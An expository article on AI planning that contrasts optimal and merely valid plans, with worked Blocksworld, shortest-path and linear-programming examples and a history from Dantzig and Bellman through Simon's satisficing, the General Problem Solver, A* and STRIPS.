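# Planning as choosing actions to reach objectives: optimal plans and plans that merely work

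## What a planning problem is and what counts as solving it

Planning is the task of choosing actions that will meet an objective, given a description of what each action does. An airline drawing up crew rosters and a robot working out how to clear a table both face this kind of task. Researchers in artificial intelligence write programs called planners, which take a description of the current situation, the available actions and the objective, and return a plan. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, traces planning research to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. He contrasts planning with two other ways of deciding what to do next. A programmer can hardwire a robot's responses, or the robot can learn them from experience and examples. A planner instead computes them from a model of the actions and the goal.

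Someone who asks for a plan may want the best one, or may accept any plan that works. The two tasks require different amounts of computation and different ways of judging the result. As early as 1971, the planner STRIPS accepted any sequence of actions that reached its goal, while the demand for a best plan came from operations research and the study of shortest paths. This history conflicts with a common account in which planning once meant finding the best plan and researchers later relaxed the requirement.

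### States, actions, goals and plans

The simplest form of the task, classical planning, assumes that the planner knows the starting situation completely and that every action has exactly one outcome. (Where outcomes are uncertain, planners often look for a policy, a rule giving an action for every state.)

A *state* is one complete way the world could be, as far as the problem is concerned. How much detail to include is a modelling choice. LaValle (2020), in *Problem Formulation*, gives the example of a robot moving around France, whose states should leave out which light bulbs are on in China because irrelevant detail can make a manageable problem intractable. An *action* turns one state into another. It has conditions that must hold before anyone can carry it out, effects, which are the changes it makes, and a cost, which may stand for time, money, fuel or simply one step. The *initial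 state* is where the plan begins. A *goal* is a condition that a final state either satisfies or does not. A *valid plan* is a sequence of actions that someone can carry out from the initial state and that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Many papers use "plan" only for sequences that pass this test, but the word "valid" is useful because planners and people also propose sequences that fail it.

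In notation close to Geffner's, a planning problem consists of:

- a finite set of states S, which includes an initial state s₀
- a set of goal states G ⊆ S
- for each state s, the set A(s) of actions whose conditions hold in s
- a transition function f, where f(s, a) is the state that results from doing a in s
- a cost c(a) ≥ 0 for each action a.

A sequence π = (a₁, …, aₙ) passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). It is a valid plan if every aᵢ belongs to A(sᵢ₋₁) and sₙ belongs to G. Its cost is C(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ). C\* is the lowest cost of any valid plan, and an *optimal plan* is a valid plan with C(π) = C\*. If every action has cost 1, the optimal plans are the shortest ones.

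Nobody writes out S in full except for very small problems. Planning languages usually describe a state by the facts that are true in it, so n facts allow 2ⁿ states, and thirty facts allow more than a billion. Geffner calculates that a program generating ten million states a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to list the states that a hundred facts allow. Planning languages describe an action with three short lists: the facts it requires, adds and deletes. To apply an action, a planner removes the deleted facts from the state and then puts in the added ones, which gives f(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). The goal is also a list of facts, and any state containing all of them is a goal state.

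The standard notation for such descriptions is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. A PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file declares the types of object, the kinds of fact and the actions. Actions take parameters, so a single entry for "stack x on y" covers every pair of blocks. The problem file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file can be used with any number of problem files. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011), which extended the language for the 2002 International Planning Competition, kept to McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", meaning that the files should describe how the world behaves, without hints on how to search for a plan.

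### Goals, costs and grades of plan

The word "objective" can mean a goal, which a plan either reaches or doesn't. It can also mean a quantity to minimize or maximize, which ranks plans from better to worse. LaValle (2020) calls these two concerns feasibility and optimality, and counts a plan as optimal only if it also reaches the goal.

A plan is therefore optimal only with respect to a stated cost. PDDL2.1 has an optional field for stating it, the plan metric, and Fox and Long point out that the same initial state and goal can have entirely different optimal plans under different metrics. For example, one delivery route may be optimal for time and another for fuel. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) uses the example of a general comparing battle plans. Two generals may weigh danger to equipment, danger to civilians and the proximity of journalists differently,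 so the optimal plan for one need not be optimal for the other.

A goal can be written as a cost. In *Discrete Optimal Planning* (2020), LaValle adds a final term to the cost of every plan: zero if the plan ends in a goal state, infinity if it does not. If every action costs zero, all valid plans cost zero, so minimising the cost means finding any plan that works. If every action costs one, it means finding the shortest plan that works. If the final term varies between goal states, a plan can meet the goal to a greater or lesser degree. The infinite penalty, which LaValle calls a trick, lets one formula cover both finding any valid plan and finding the shortest one, but it does not make the two problems equally hard.

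A badly stated cost can leave a problem with no optimal plan. If some loop of actions has a negative total cost, LaValle's *Optimal Plans of Unspecified Lengths* (2020) explains, a plan can lower its cost without limit by repeating the loop. A more common difficulty is that people cannot say what they want to minimise. LaValle lists this among the reasons to settle for a feasible plan. It is a good reason, because a plan that is optimal for the wrong cost may serve its user no better than any other valid plan.

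There are intermediate grades between a plan that merely works and an optimal one. A *satisfactory plan* is a valid plan that meets a stated standard of quality short of the optimum, such as a budget b, so that C(π) ≤ b. A *bounded-suboptimal plan* is a valid plan guaranteed to cost at most a stated multiple of the optimum, so that C(π) ≤ βC\* for some β ≥ 1. Anyone can check whether a plan meets a budget by adding up the costs of its actions. The optimum C\* is usually unknown in advance, so a guarantee about βC\* has to come from the algorithm that produced the plan. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) examines weighted A\*, the most popular algorithm of this kind, on 568 problems and concludes that its bound is often very loose, meaning that its plans tend to cost much less than the guarantee allows.

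The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, calls a solution "satisficing" if it is good enough by some description of what is adequate, as when a person tells a robot to take out three items of trash. Planning researchers use the word more loosely. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses *satisficing planning* to mean planning in which any valid plan will do, whatever its cost.

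### Three blocks on a table

In Blocksworld, the field's standard test problem, a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks using a hand that can hold one block at a time. In an example with three blocks, A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have A on C. There are four kinds of action, each with a cost of 1. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and it is not in the hand.

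| Action | Facts required | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put-down x | hand holds x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x |
| stack x on y | hand holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

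The direct plan unstacks A from B and stacks A on C, at a cost of 2. The detour plan unstacks A from B, puts A on the table, picks it up again and stacks it on C, at a cost of 4. The broken plan is to pick up A and stack it on C. It fails at the first action, because pick-up requires a block that is on the table, and A is on B.

A checker has to test the conditions of every action as well as whether the goal holds at the end. Suppose it ignored the failed condition in the broken plan and applied the effects anyway. The final facts would include "A on C", as the goal requires, but they would also still include "A on B", because pick-up does not delete that fact, so A would be in two places.

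Several measures quantify these differences. The *quality ratio* is C\*/C(π), the optimal cost divided by the plan's cost. Its best value is 1, and an unsolved problem scores 0. The *optimality gap* is (C(π) − C\*)/C\*, the extra cost as a fraction of the optimal cost.

| Plan | Cost | Validity | Optimality | Quality ratio | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
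| Detour | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Broken | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The direct plan and the detour plan get the same validity score, although the detour costs twice as much. On optimality, the detour plan scores zero even though it reaches the goal, the same as the broken plan, which cannot start. The quality ratio distinguishes all three, but averaging can hide the differences. A planner with a mean ratio of 0.5 may have solved every problem at twice the optimal cost, or solved half of them optimally and the rest not at all. When nobody knows the optimal cost, evaluators use the best known cost instead, so the ratio depends on how good that reference is. If nobody had found a lower-cost plan than the detour, the detour would score 1. None of these scores shows that the broken plan differs from the direct plan only in having "pick up" where it should have "unstack".

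Whether the detour plan satisfies a user depends on the standard. It fits a budget of four actions but not three, and it meets a guarantee with β = 2 but not one with β = 1.5.

A plan's cost depends on the model. Geffner's version of Blocksworld has a single action that moves a block from one place to another, so the direct plan costs 1 and the detour costs 2. In the four-action version, if pick-up and put-down cost nothing, both plans cost 2 and both are optimal.

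### Valid for the problem as written

A plan is valid only relative to a model. If A were glued to B, the direct plan would still be valid for the description above, but it would fail on the real table. Models can also contain errors that go unnoticed for years. Floortile is a standard test domain in which robots move over a grid of tiles. Pereira and colleagues found a Floortile problem from the 2023 planning competition whose initial state listed one tile as both occupied by a robot and clear. A plan that moved a second robot onto that tile would therefore count as valid. The competition organisers have since corrected the file.

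Whether a plan is valid also depends on how the goal is written. The goal "A on C" places no condition on B or on the hand, so a three-action plan that stacks A on C and then picks up B is valid too. Someone who expected a tower of three blocks would not get one from any of these plans. Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives a more extreme example, in which a robot is told to take all of the trash to the garbage can. A robot that took everything in the building there would satisfy the goal as worded.

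*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a formal planning problem fails to match the request behind it, by having language models translate English descriptions into PDDL. Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent expressed the problem in the description. To tell the difference, the researchers wrote an algorithm that fills in whatever the goal leaves implicit and then tests whether two files represent the same problem. Checking that a plan was valid would not have caught these errors, because a planner given a solvable but mistaken file would return a valid plan for the wrong problem.

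Some goals cannot be expressed in PDDL, so there is no formal goal against which to check a plan. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses a benchmark of 90 goals in ordinary language, more than half of them from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL. The benchmark deliberately includes 45 goals that PDDL can express and 45 that it cannot, so the split doesn't show how common inexpressible goals are.

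### Checking a plan and certifying an optimum

Once the problem is written down, checking a plan's validity requires only the plan and the model. A program called a validator starts from the initial state, tests each action's conditions and applies its effects in turn, then tests the goal. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, express the same procedure as a recursive definition. An empty plan leads from a state only to itself. A longer plan leads from s to s′ if the conditions of its first action hold in s and the rest of the plan leads from the resulting state to s′. Such a validator examines only the states the plan visits, and it rejects the broken plan at the first action.

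The procedure depends on agreement about what the language means. Howey and Long, who wrote the widely used validator VAL, say in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003) that they could build it because the 2002 competition had settled on a meaning for PDDL2.1. But *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) notes that ambiguities in planning languages still led to different readings of what a correct plan is when actions take time and may overlap.

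Validators can also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse the facts P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) because their letters are the same when run together, and they constructed incorrect plans that VAL accepted because of this bug. Their own validator has a machine-checked proof that it accepts exactly the valid plans, but the proof does not cover the code that reads the files. It ran about as fast as VAL on problems from past competitions.

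Optimality is harder to check than validity. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that a plan is evidence of its own validity. However, the plan does not show that every lower-cost plan fails. Cushing (2011), in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, divides an optimal search into a "discovery" part, which finds the solution, and a "proof" part, which verifies that it is optimal.

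For the three blocks, the proof that the direct plan is optimal is short. The empty plan fails because A is not on C at the start. The only actions possible in the initial state are unstacking A from B and picking up C. Either one leaves a block in the hand and A not on C, so no plan of cost 1 works. Larger problems have many more alternative plans, and the number can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

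Dold and colleagues turn this kind of argument into a certificate that an independent program can verify. To show that no plan costs less than a bound B, the planner describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost spent on reaching it. It then proves three things:

- The set contains the initial state at cost 0.
- Any action that starts from a pair in the set and keeps the cost below B leads to another pair in the set.
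- The set contains no goal state at a cost below B.

The set then includes every state a plan can reach at a cost below B, and none of them is a goal state. An ordinary validator confirms that the plan is valid and costs exactly B, and together these results prove it optimal. In their analysis of A\*, the most common search algorithm for optimal planning, recording the proof adds only a constant factor to the running time. The certificate can still be very long because it has an entry for every state the search examined in full.

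General knowledge about the domain can replace some of this enumeration. In the example, A must leave B and then arrive on C, and no single action does both, so every valid plan costs at least 2. Finding this lower bound requires no search. Planners compute such bounds with a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates, and A\* with an admissible heuristic returns an optimal plan whenever a valid plan exists. One of Pereira and colleagues' heuristics estimates the remaining cost for a lift that carries passengers between floors. Each waiting passenger must still board and leave, which takes two actions, and each passenger on board must still leave, which takes one. The lift must also move at least once for each floor, other than its current one, where somebody has to get on or off. The heuristic is admissible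 because the sum of these actions and movements never exceeds the true remaining cost.

A plan is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost, while an algorithm is optimal, in the sense that matters here, if it does the least work among algorithms that offer the same guarantee. Two planners may return plans of equal cost after very different amounts of searching. For LeanPlan, a system by Pereira and colleagues, a language model wrote the heuristics and machine-checked proofs that they are admissible. LeanPlan and Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, both guarantee optimal plans, so they were compared on effort. LeanPlan usually examined fewer states, and it solved 281 of 900 competition problems, while Scorpion solved 221.

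Users may care about both the quality of a plan and the work needed to find it. Hansson and Mayer describe a general choosing between two colonels, one who needs three days to produce a brilliant and safe plan and one who can produce a somewhat risky plan in three hours. If time is short, the general may do better with the riskier plan. Hansson and Mayer argue that no algorithm can guarantee the best combination of plan and effort. Such an algorithm would have to generate the states along its chosen plan to have a complete plan to return. It could generate no others, because a run that skipped them would have found the same plan with less work. But an algorithm that has looked only at its own plan cannot rule out one with a lower cost. The argument assumes that the algorithm can learn what an action does only by trying it out in the search, and Hansson and Mayer allow an exception for prior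 knowledge. An admissible heuristic is knowledge of that kind. If its estimate at the initial state equals the cost of the plan, as it does for the direct plan and the lower bound of 2, the plan is optimal and no further search is necessary.

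## 1947 to 1975: the search for the best plan and the search for any plan

The mathematical search for a best plan began in military logistics. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the United States Air Force, was trying to mechanise the planning of training, supply and deployment. The armed forces called such a plan a "program", which gave Dantzig's method, linear programming, its name. The method became a foundation of operations research, the study of how organisations should use people, equipment and money.

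Linear programming deals with quantities, such as the numbers of trucks and tanks that a factory should build. There are limits on what the factory can use, and there is a total that the planner wants to make as large or as small as possible. Both must be linear, which means that every truck takes the same resources and adds the same value, however many trucks there are. Suppose the factory has 12 units of steel and 8 units of labour. A truck takes one unit of each and is worth 1. A tank takes three units of steel and one of labour, and is worth 2. With x trucks and y tanks, the problem is to

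maximise x + 2y, subject to x + 3y ≤ 12, x + y ≤ 8, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Three trucks and two tanks need 9 units of steel and 5 of labour, so they are a *feasible* program, worth 7. The feasible programs fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (8, 0), (6, 2) and (0, 4). Dantzig's algorithm, the simplex method, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a neighbouring corner with a higher total until there is none. Here it can go from (0, 0), worth nothing, to (0, 4), worth 8, and then to (6, 2), worth 10, where it stops. Because the problem is linear, no other feasible program is worth more. The two limits confirm this, since adding them gives 2x + 4y ≤ 20 and halving the result gives x + 2y ≤ 10.

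Operations researchers did not always want the best program. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon reported that people working with linear programming commonly distinguished computing whether a program was feasible from computing the optimal one. His example was a mobilisation plan, which is feasible if it requires no more workers and no more steel than the economy has. He pointed out that a planner who only needs the total to reach some minimum can add that minimum as another limit. For the factory, the limit x + 2y ≥ 7 replaces the instruction to maximise, and three trucks and two tanks are then an acceptable answer. Simon thought this would often be good enough, provided that the planner could set the minimum sensibly.

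### Bellman's principle of optimality

The factory's program is a list of amounts, and it does not matter which vehicle comes first, but many plans depend on order. In the early 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, in which "programming" again meant planning, for sequences of decisions. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose main client was the Air Force.

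The method depends on what Bellman called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision in an optimal plan is, the remaining decisions must themselves be an optimal plan for the state to which it leads. If they were not, the planner could replace them with a better remainder and lower the total cost, so the original plan would not have been optimal. Let V(s) be the lowest cost of reaching a goal from state s. Then V(s) = 0 if s is a goal state, and otherwise

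V(s) = min [c(a) + V(f(s, a))],

where the minimum is over all actions a that are possible in s. As before, c(a) is the cost of the action and f(s, a) is the state that results from it.

A small road map shows the calculation. A driver wants the shortest route from Start to End, and all the roads are one-way.

| From | Roads and their lengths |
|---|---|
| Start | to P, 2; to Q, 4; to T, 2 |
| P | to R, 6; to End, 10 |
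| Q | to R, 1 |
| R | to End, 3 |
| T | to End, 10 |

The calculation starts at the goal and works backward:

- V(End) = 0
- V(R) = 3 + 0 = 3
- V(Q) = 1 + 3 = 4
- V(P) = min(6 + 3, 10 + 0) = 9
- V(T) = 10 + 0 = 10
- V(Start) = min(2 + 9, 4 + 4, 2 + 10) = 8

The best route therefore runs from Start through Q and R to End, with a length of 8. A driver who took one of the shortest roads out of Start would go to P or T and travel at least 11.

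Listing all four routes would be just as easy on a map this small. Bellman's method has the advantage of computing the distance from R once and using it for every route through R. Suppose a journey has ten stages with a choice of ten towns at each, and roads from every town to all the towns of the next stage. There are ten billion routes but only 920 roads, and the method processes each road once.

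The calculation also gives the best next move from every town, so a driver who ends up in P by mistake knows to continue through R. Together, these moves form a policy. Researchers later used the same recursion for problems with uncertain outcomes, called Markov decision processes. But the method requires computing a value for every state, including the many that the best plan never visits. Bellman called the explosive growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality.

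### Simon's aspiration level

Simon wrote the first draft of his 1955 paper as a consultant to RAND, where Bellman was developing dynamic programming. Simon was trained as an economist and political scientist, and he criticized the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows all the alternatives, can rank every outcome and can calculate which choice is best. Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform, or could perform, these calculations. He wanted a theory of rational choice that a creature with limited information and computing power could follow.

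Simon's main simplification was to give outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of Simon's replies to this objection was that the seller may never see both offers together, because the seller must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. Taking the first satisfactory offer is then a definite procedure that does not require comparing all the alternatives.

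The aspiration level rises when a person easily finds satisfactory alternatives and falls when they are hard to find. This helps explain how people avoid stopping too early because the standard is too low, or searching forever because nothing can meet it. When satisfactory alternatives are hard to find, a person may also keep the same standard and look for new alternatives. Simon described such a person as more persistent.

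A standard can also have several parts. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, but have no common unit for trading one against another. An optimiser needs such a unit, because otherwise there may be no single best job. Simon's chooser can do without one by setting a minimum for each part and accepting a job that meets them all.

Simon treated satisfactory choice and optimal choice as compatible. In an appendix he showed how a seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could calculate the best acceptance price for each day. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, it is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything below $15,000. A seller who follows that rule and waits past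 the first day will get $16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below $16,000. Each day's acceptance price equals what the seller can expect from waiting, and the calculation runs backward from the last day, as on the road map.

The difficulty is that the seller must know almost everything about the probability of every future offer. Simon suggested that a real seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts, without calculating any probabilities. He thought people found this kind of adjustment "good enough" and could manage it in a wide range of practical situations.

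Simon acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He called it "casual empiricism" and made no claim about how often people use these simplifications. His most specific figures came from chess. A player who looks for a clearly winning position, and then for a move that forces it, does not have to grade every position on a fine scale. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than a hundred in each position. The experiment indicates how much work a player can save, but Simon did not compare the moves he found this way with the best ones.

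The 1955 paper uses the word "satisfactory" throughout. "Satisfice" appeared a year later, in an article Simon wrote for psychologists. He concluded there that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise.

### The General Problem Solver

Simon soon wrote a computer program, the General Problem Solver, with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND. It looked for a solution without looking for the best one, and they intended it partly as a model of how people think. Its central method was *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that type. If the conditions for the action do not hold, meeting them becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method to it.

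Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car will not start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. Each obstacle determines what to think about next, so the parent never considers the many actions that have nothing to do with cars or batteries.

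This procedure ends when no difference remains between the situation and the goal. It does not compare the costs of complete plans, so the parent does not ask whether a taxi would be cheaper than a battery.

Planning researchers later put this program at the start of their history. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990) opens its chapter on the field's beginnings with a paper on the General Problem Solver. Operations research is older, so if Dantzig's programs count as planning, the demand for an optimum came first. But the first general program in artificial intelligence already accepted any solution, so that tradition did not begin by demanding an optimum and later give up the demand.

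### A*: a cheapest path with less searching

In the late 1960s the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, worked on both kinds of search for the same robot. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes it as a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers, a range-finder and a television camera. The researchers called it Shakey because the camera shook so much when the cart moved. It could roll between rooms and push large boxes around. Work on Shakey produced the search algorithm A\*, which finds an optimal path, and the planner STRIPS, which looks for any plan that reaches the goal. Nils Nilsson helped create both.

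Nilsson, Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael published A\* in 1968. Their paper began by contrasting two approaches to finding paths. The mathematical approach, which included dynamic programming, offered methods that were certain to find a cheapest path, but its practitioners cared more about that guarantee than about whether the computation was practical. The heuristic approach used special knowledge of a problem to reduce the work. For example, one program used diagrams to guide its search for geometry proofs, and another used rules of thumb to play checkers. Such methods generally did not guarantee the cheapest solution. The three researchers wanted to use special knowledge and keep the guarantee.

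A\* builds paths outward from the start. For each state n that it has reached, it adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path to n found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the total cost of a plan that goes through n. A\* keeps a list of *open* states, which it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the open state with the lowest f. If that state is a goal, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it *expands* the state by applying every possible action and adding the resulting states to the list, or updating their costs if it has found lower-cost paths to them.

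On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road is shorter than a straight line. Suppose these distances to End are 7 from Start, 7 from P, 3 from Q, 2 from R and 9 from T. The search then goes as follows.

| Town taken from the list | Open towns afterwards, with g + h = f |
|---|---|
| Start | Q, 4 + 3 = 7; P, 2 + 7 = 9; T, 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Q | R, 5 + 2 = 7; P, 9; T, 11 |
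| R | End, 8 + 0 = 8; P, 9; T, 11 |
| End | the search stops with a route of length 8 |

A\* never expands P or T, which means it never follows the roads out of them. Any route through P must be at least 9 long, and any route through T at least 11, so neither can beat the route of length 8.

If h is 0 everywhere, A\* uses no information about the map beyond the roads it has explored. It expands P and T first, because they are closest to Start, and expands five towns in total instead of three. End appears on the open list as soon as the algorithm expands P or T, with a route of length 12. A driver who wanted any route could stop there, but finding the shortest means continuing until End has the lowest f on the list, by which time the recorded route to it has shortened to 8.

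The proof that A\* returns a cheapest path requires that h never overestimates the remaining cost. Let C\* be the cost of a cheapest path, and suppose that A\* stops with a path of higher cost C. The argument has four steps.

1. Just before A\* stops, some state on a cheapest path is open, and A\* has already found the cheapest way to reach it. To find this state, follow the path from the start. The start itself has the right cost, and expanding a state whose recorded cost is right gives the right cost to the next state on the path. The first open state along the way is the one required. Call it n.
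2. Since h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(n) = g(n) + h(n) is no more than C\*.
3. At the goal that A\* is about to select, the remaining cost is zero, so f equals C, which is greater than C\*.
4. A\* always takes the open state with the lowest f, so it would have taken n before this goal. This contradicts the assumption that it stopped with the more expensive path.

The researchers also had to show that the search ends, so they assumed that every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Any path with enough steps then costs more than C\*, and A\* never expands the state at the end of such a path. It therefore examines a finite number of states before it reaches the goal.

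Without the condition on h, a single overestimate can make A\* miss the best route. Suppose the estimate for Q were 9 instead of 3, although the true distance is 4. Then f(Q) would be 13, and A\* would expand P and R before Q. It would stop with the route through P and R, which is 11 long.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved a result about search effort. It requires the estimates to be *consistent*, meaning that the estimate at one state is never greater than the cost of moving to another state plus the estimate there. Any other algorithm that guarantees a cheapest path and has no better information must then expand every state that A\* expands, except for differences in tie-breaking. An algorithm that skipped a state with f below C\* could not rule out a cheaper path through it.

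An algorithm that expands the fewest states may not do the least work, because calculating h also takes time. If the destination is x miles east and y miles north, the straight-line distance is √(x² + y²). The researchers noted in 1968 that (x + y)/2 is quicker to calculate and never exceeds that distance, so A\* still guarantees the cheapest path, although it may have to expand a few more towns. The same algorithm could serve a user who would accept a path that was not necessarily the cheapest, with x + y as the estimate. This estimate is sometimes too high, so the guarantee is lost, but the path is often still the cheapest and the search is often shorter. Weighted A\* later made this trade systematic by multiplying h by a fixed number.

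### STRIPS: some sequence that reaches the goal

A robot that moves boxes needs to keep track of many facts besides its own position. Cordell Green, also at SRI, had tried to make plans by proving theorems. To get a box to a certain place, his system tried to prove that a state exists in which the box is there, then extracted the plan from the proof. The system needed explicit statements of everything each action leaves unchanged. For example, a rule for moving the robot needed another rule that the boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. The difficulty of stating what does not change is called the *frame problem*.

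Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, proposed a convention for handling the frame problem. An action's description lists only the facts that the action changes, and the planner assumes that everything else stays the same. Each action, or "operator", has a condition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, the form that PDDL later adopted. Pushing object k from place m to place n, for example, requires both the robot and the object to be at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called this representation arguably the key technical contribution of STRIPS. They also called its treatment of the frame problem "vague and flawed" and said that it took many years for anyone to make the ideas precise.

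STRIPS used theorem proving only to answer questions about a single state, such as whether the goal holds there or whether the robot can perform an action. It used means-ends analysis to search through the states. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson explain the procedure in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972) with the example of a robot in room R1 that has to fetch a box from the adjoining room R2.

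1. STRIPS tries to prove from the initial state that there is a box in R1. The attempt fails, but it would succeed if the box from R2 were in R1.
2. STRIPS looks for an action that adds this fact and finds one for pushing an object through a door. For this action, the robot and the box must be in the same room, with a door from there to R1. That condition becomes the new subgoal.
3. The subgoal fails as well, because the robot is not in R2. An action for going through a door would put it there, and the conditions for that action already hold.
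4. STRIPS applies the action to its description of the world, finds that the robot can now push the box, applies the pushing action and proves the original goal.

The plan is to go through the door into R2 and push the box through it into R1. The unfinished proof at each stage serves the same purpose as a "difference" in the General Problem Solver. It shows which fact is missing, and the planner considers only actions that could supply that fact.

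In this example the plan is also the shortest, but the procedure does not ensure that. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, define the planner's task as finding "some composition of operators" that turns the initial state into one that satisfies the goal. The 1970 note has the same definition, which does not include a cost or require the plan to be short.

Cost does appear elsewhere in the 1971 paper. STRIPS chose which unfinished part of the search to work on next using a score that took account of the number and difficulty of the remaining subgoals and "the cost of the operators applied so far". This cost resembles the g in A\*, but STRIPS ended its search at the first plan that reached the goal, with no guarantee that this plan had the lowest cost.

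One of the three test problems shows the result. The robot had to turn on a light switch that was too high to reach from the floor. STRIPS produced this plan:

1. Go to box 1.
2. Climb onto the box.
3. Climb off the box.
4. Push the box to the light switch.
5. Climb onto the box.
6. Turn on the light.

The second and third steps achieve nothing. The other four are the minimum, because the robot must reach the box, push it, climb it and turn on the light. If every action counts as 1, the plan's quality ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. Fikes and Nilsson called it an "interesting but non-optimal solution" and attributed it to the program's tendency to follow one line of search deeply before trying others. Their figures support this explanation. STRIPS applied six actions to its model of the world during the search, and all six ended up in the plan. It had the robot climb the box too early, and instead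 of going back to an earlier state, it had the robot climb down and continued from there. The search took 113 seconds of computing time, 83 of them on proving theorems.

The same laboratory produced STRIPS two years after A\*, for the same robot. According to the retrospective by Fikes and Nilsson, STRIPS combined the tradition of the General Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes was "steeped in" when he arrived at SRI from Carnegie Mellon University in 1969, with the work of Nilsson's group on logic and theorem proving. STRIPS accepted any plan that reached the goal, an approach it took from the General Problem Solver, which was older than A\*. The retrospective does not mention any decision to lower the standard set by A\*. Its definition of the classical planning problem, written more than twenty years after the first note on STRIPS, still does not mention cost.

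The software that carried out Shakey's plans was also designed to keep using a workable plan rather than look for a better one. After each action, it checked whether the conditions for completing the rest of the plan still held. It first checked whether the robot had already reached the goal, then whether the conditions for the last step held, then those for the last two steps, and so on. This let the robot skip steps that luck had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. The system made a new plan only if no part of the existing one could be used. Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged that a new plan might sometimes have been more efficient, but they kept the old one because they assumed that replanning took a lot of computation.

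### The cheapest search for any solution

In 1975 Simon and Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, applied optimisation to the search itself. They assumed that any solution would do and looked for the search order with the lowest expected cost. *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, a 1991 paper by Geiger and Barnett, retells Simon and Kadane's example of a digger looking for treasure. Chests may lie at several sites. The digger knows the chance of finding one at each site and the cost of digging there, and stops at the first chest. Finding nothing at one site does not change the chances at the others.

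Suppose site A has a 0.5 chance of containing a chest and costs 10 to dig, while site B has a 0.2 chance and costs 2. If the digger starts with A, there is a 0.5 chance of having to dig B as well, so the expected cost is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. If the digger starts with B, there is a 0.8 chance of having to dig A as well, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. It is better to start with B, although A is more than twice as likely to contain a chest. The chance of finding a chest is 0.6 in either order.

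The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let the two sites have chances p₁ and p₂ and costs c₁ and c₂. Digging the first site before the second is cheaper if

c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ < c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁.

Subtracting c₁ + c₂ from both sides leaves −p₁c₂ < −p₂c₁, which is the same as p₁/c₁ > p₂/c₂. The digger should therefore begin with the site that has the higher ratio of chance to cost. This ratio is 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. With more sites, swapping any two neighbours whose ratios are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost, so the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest.

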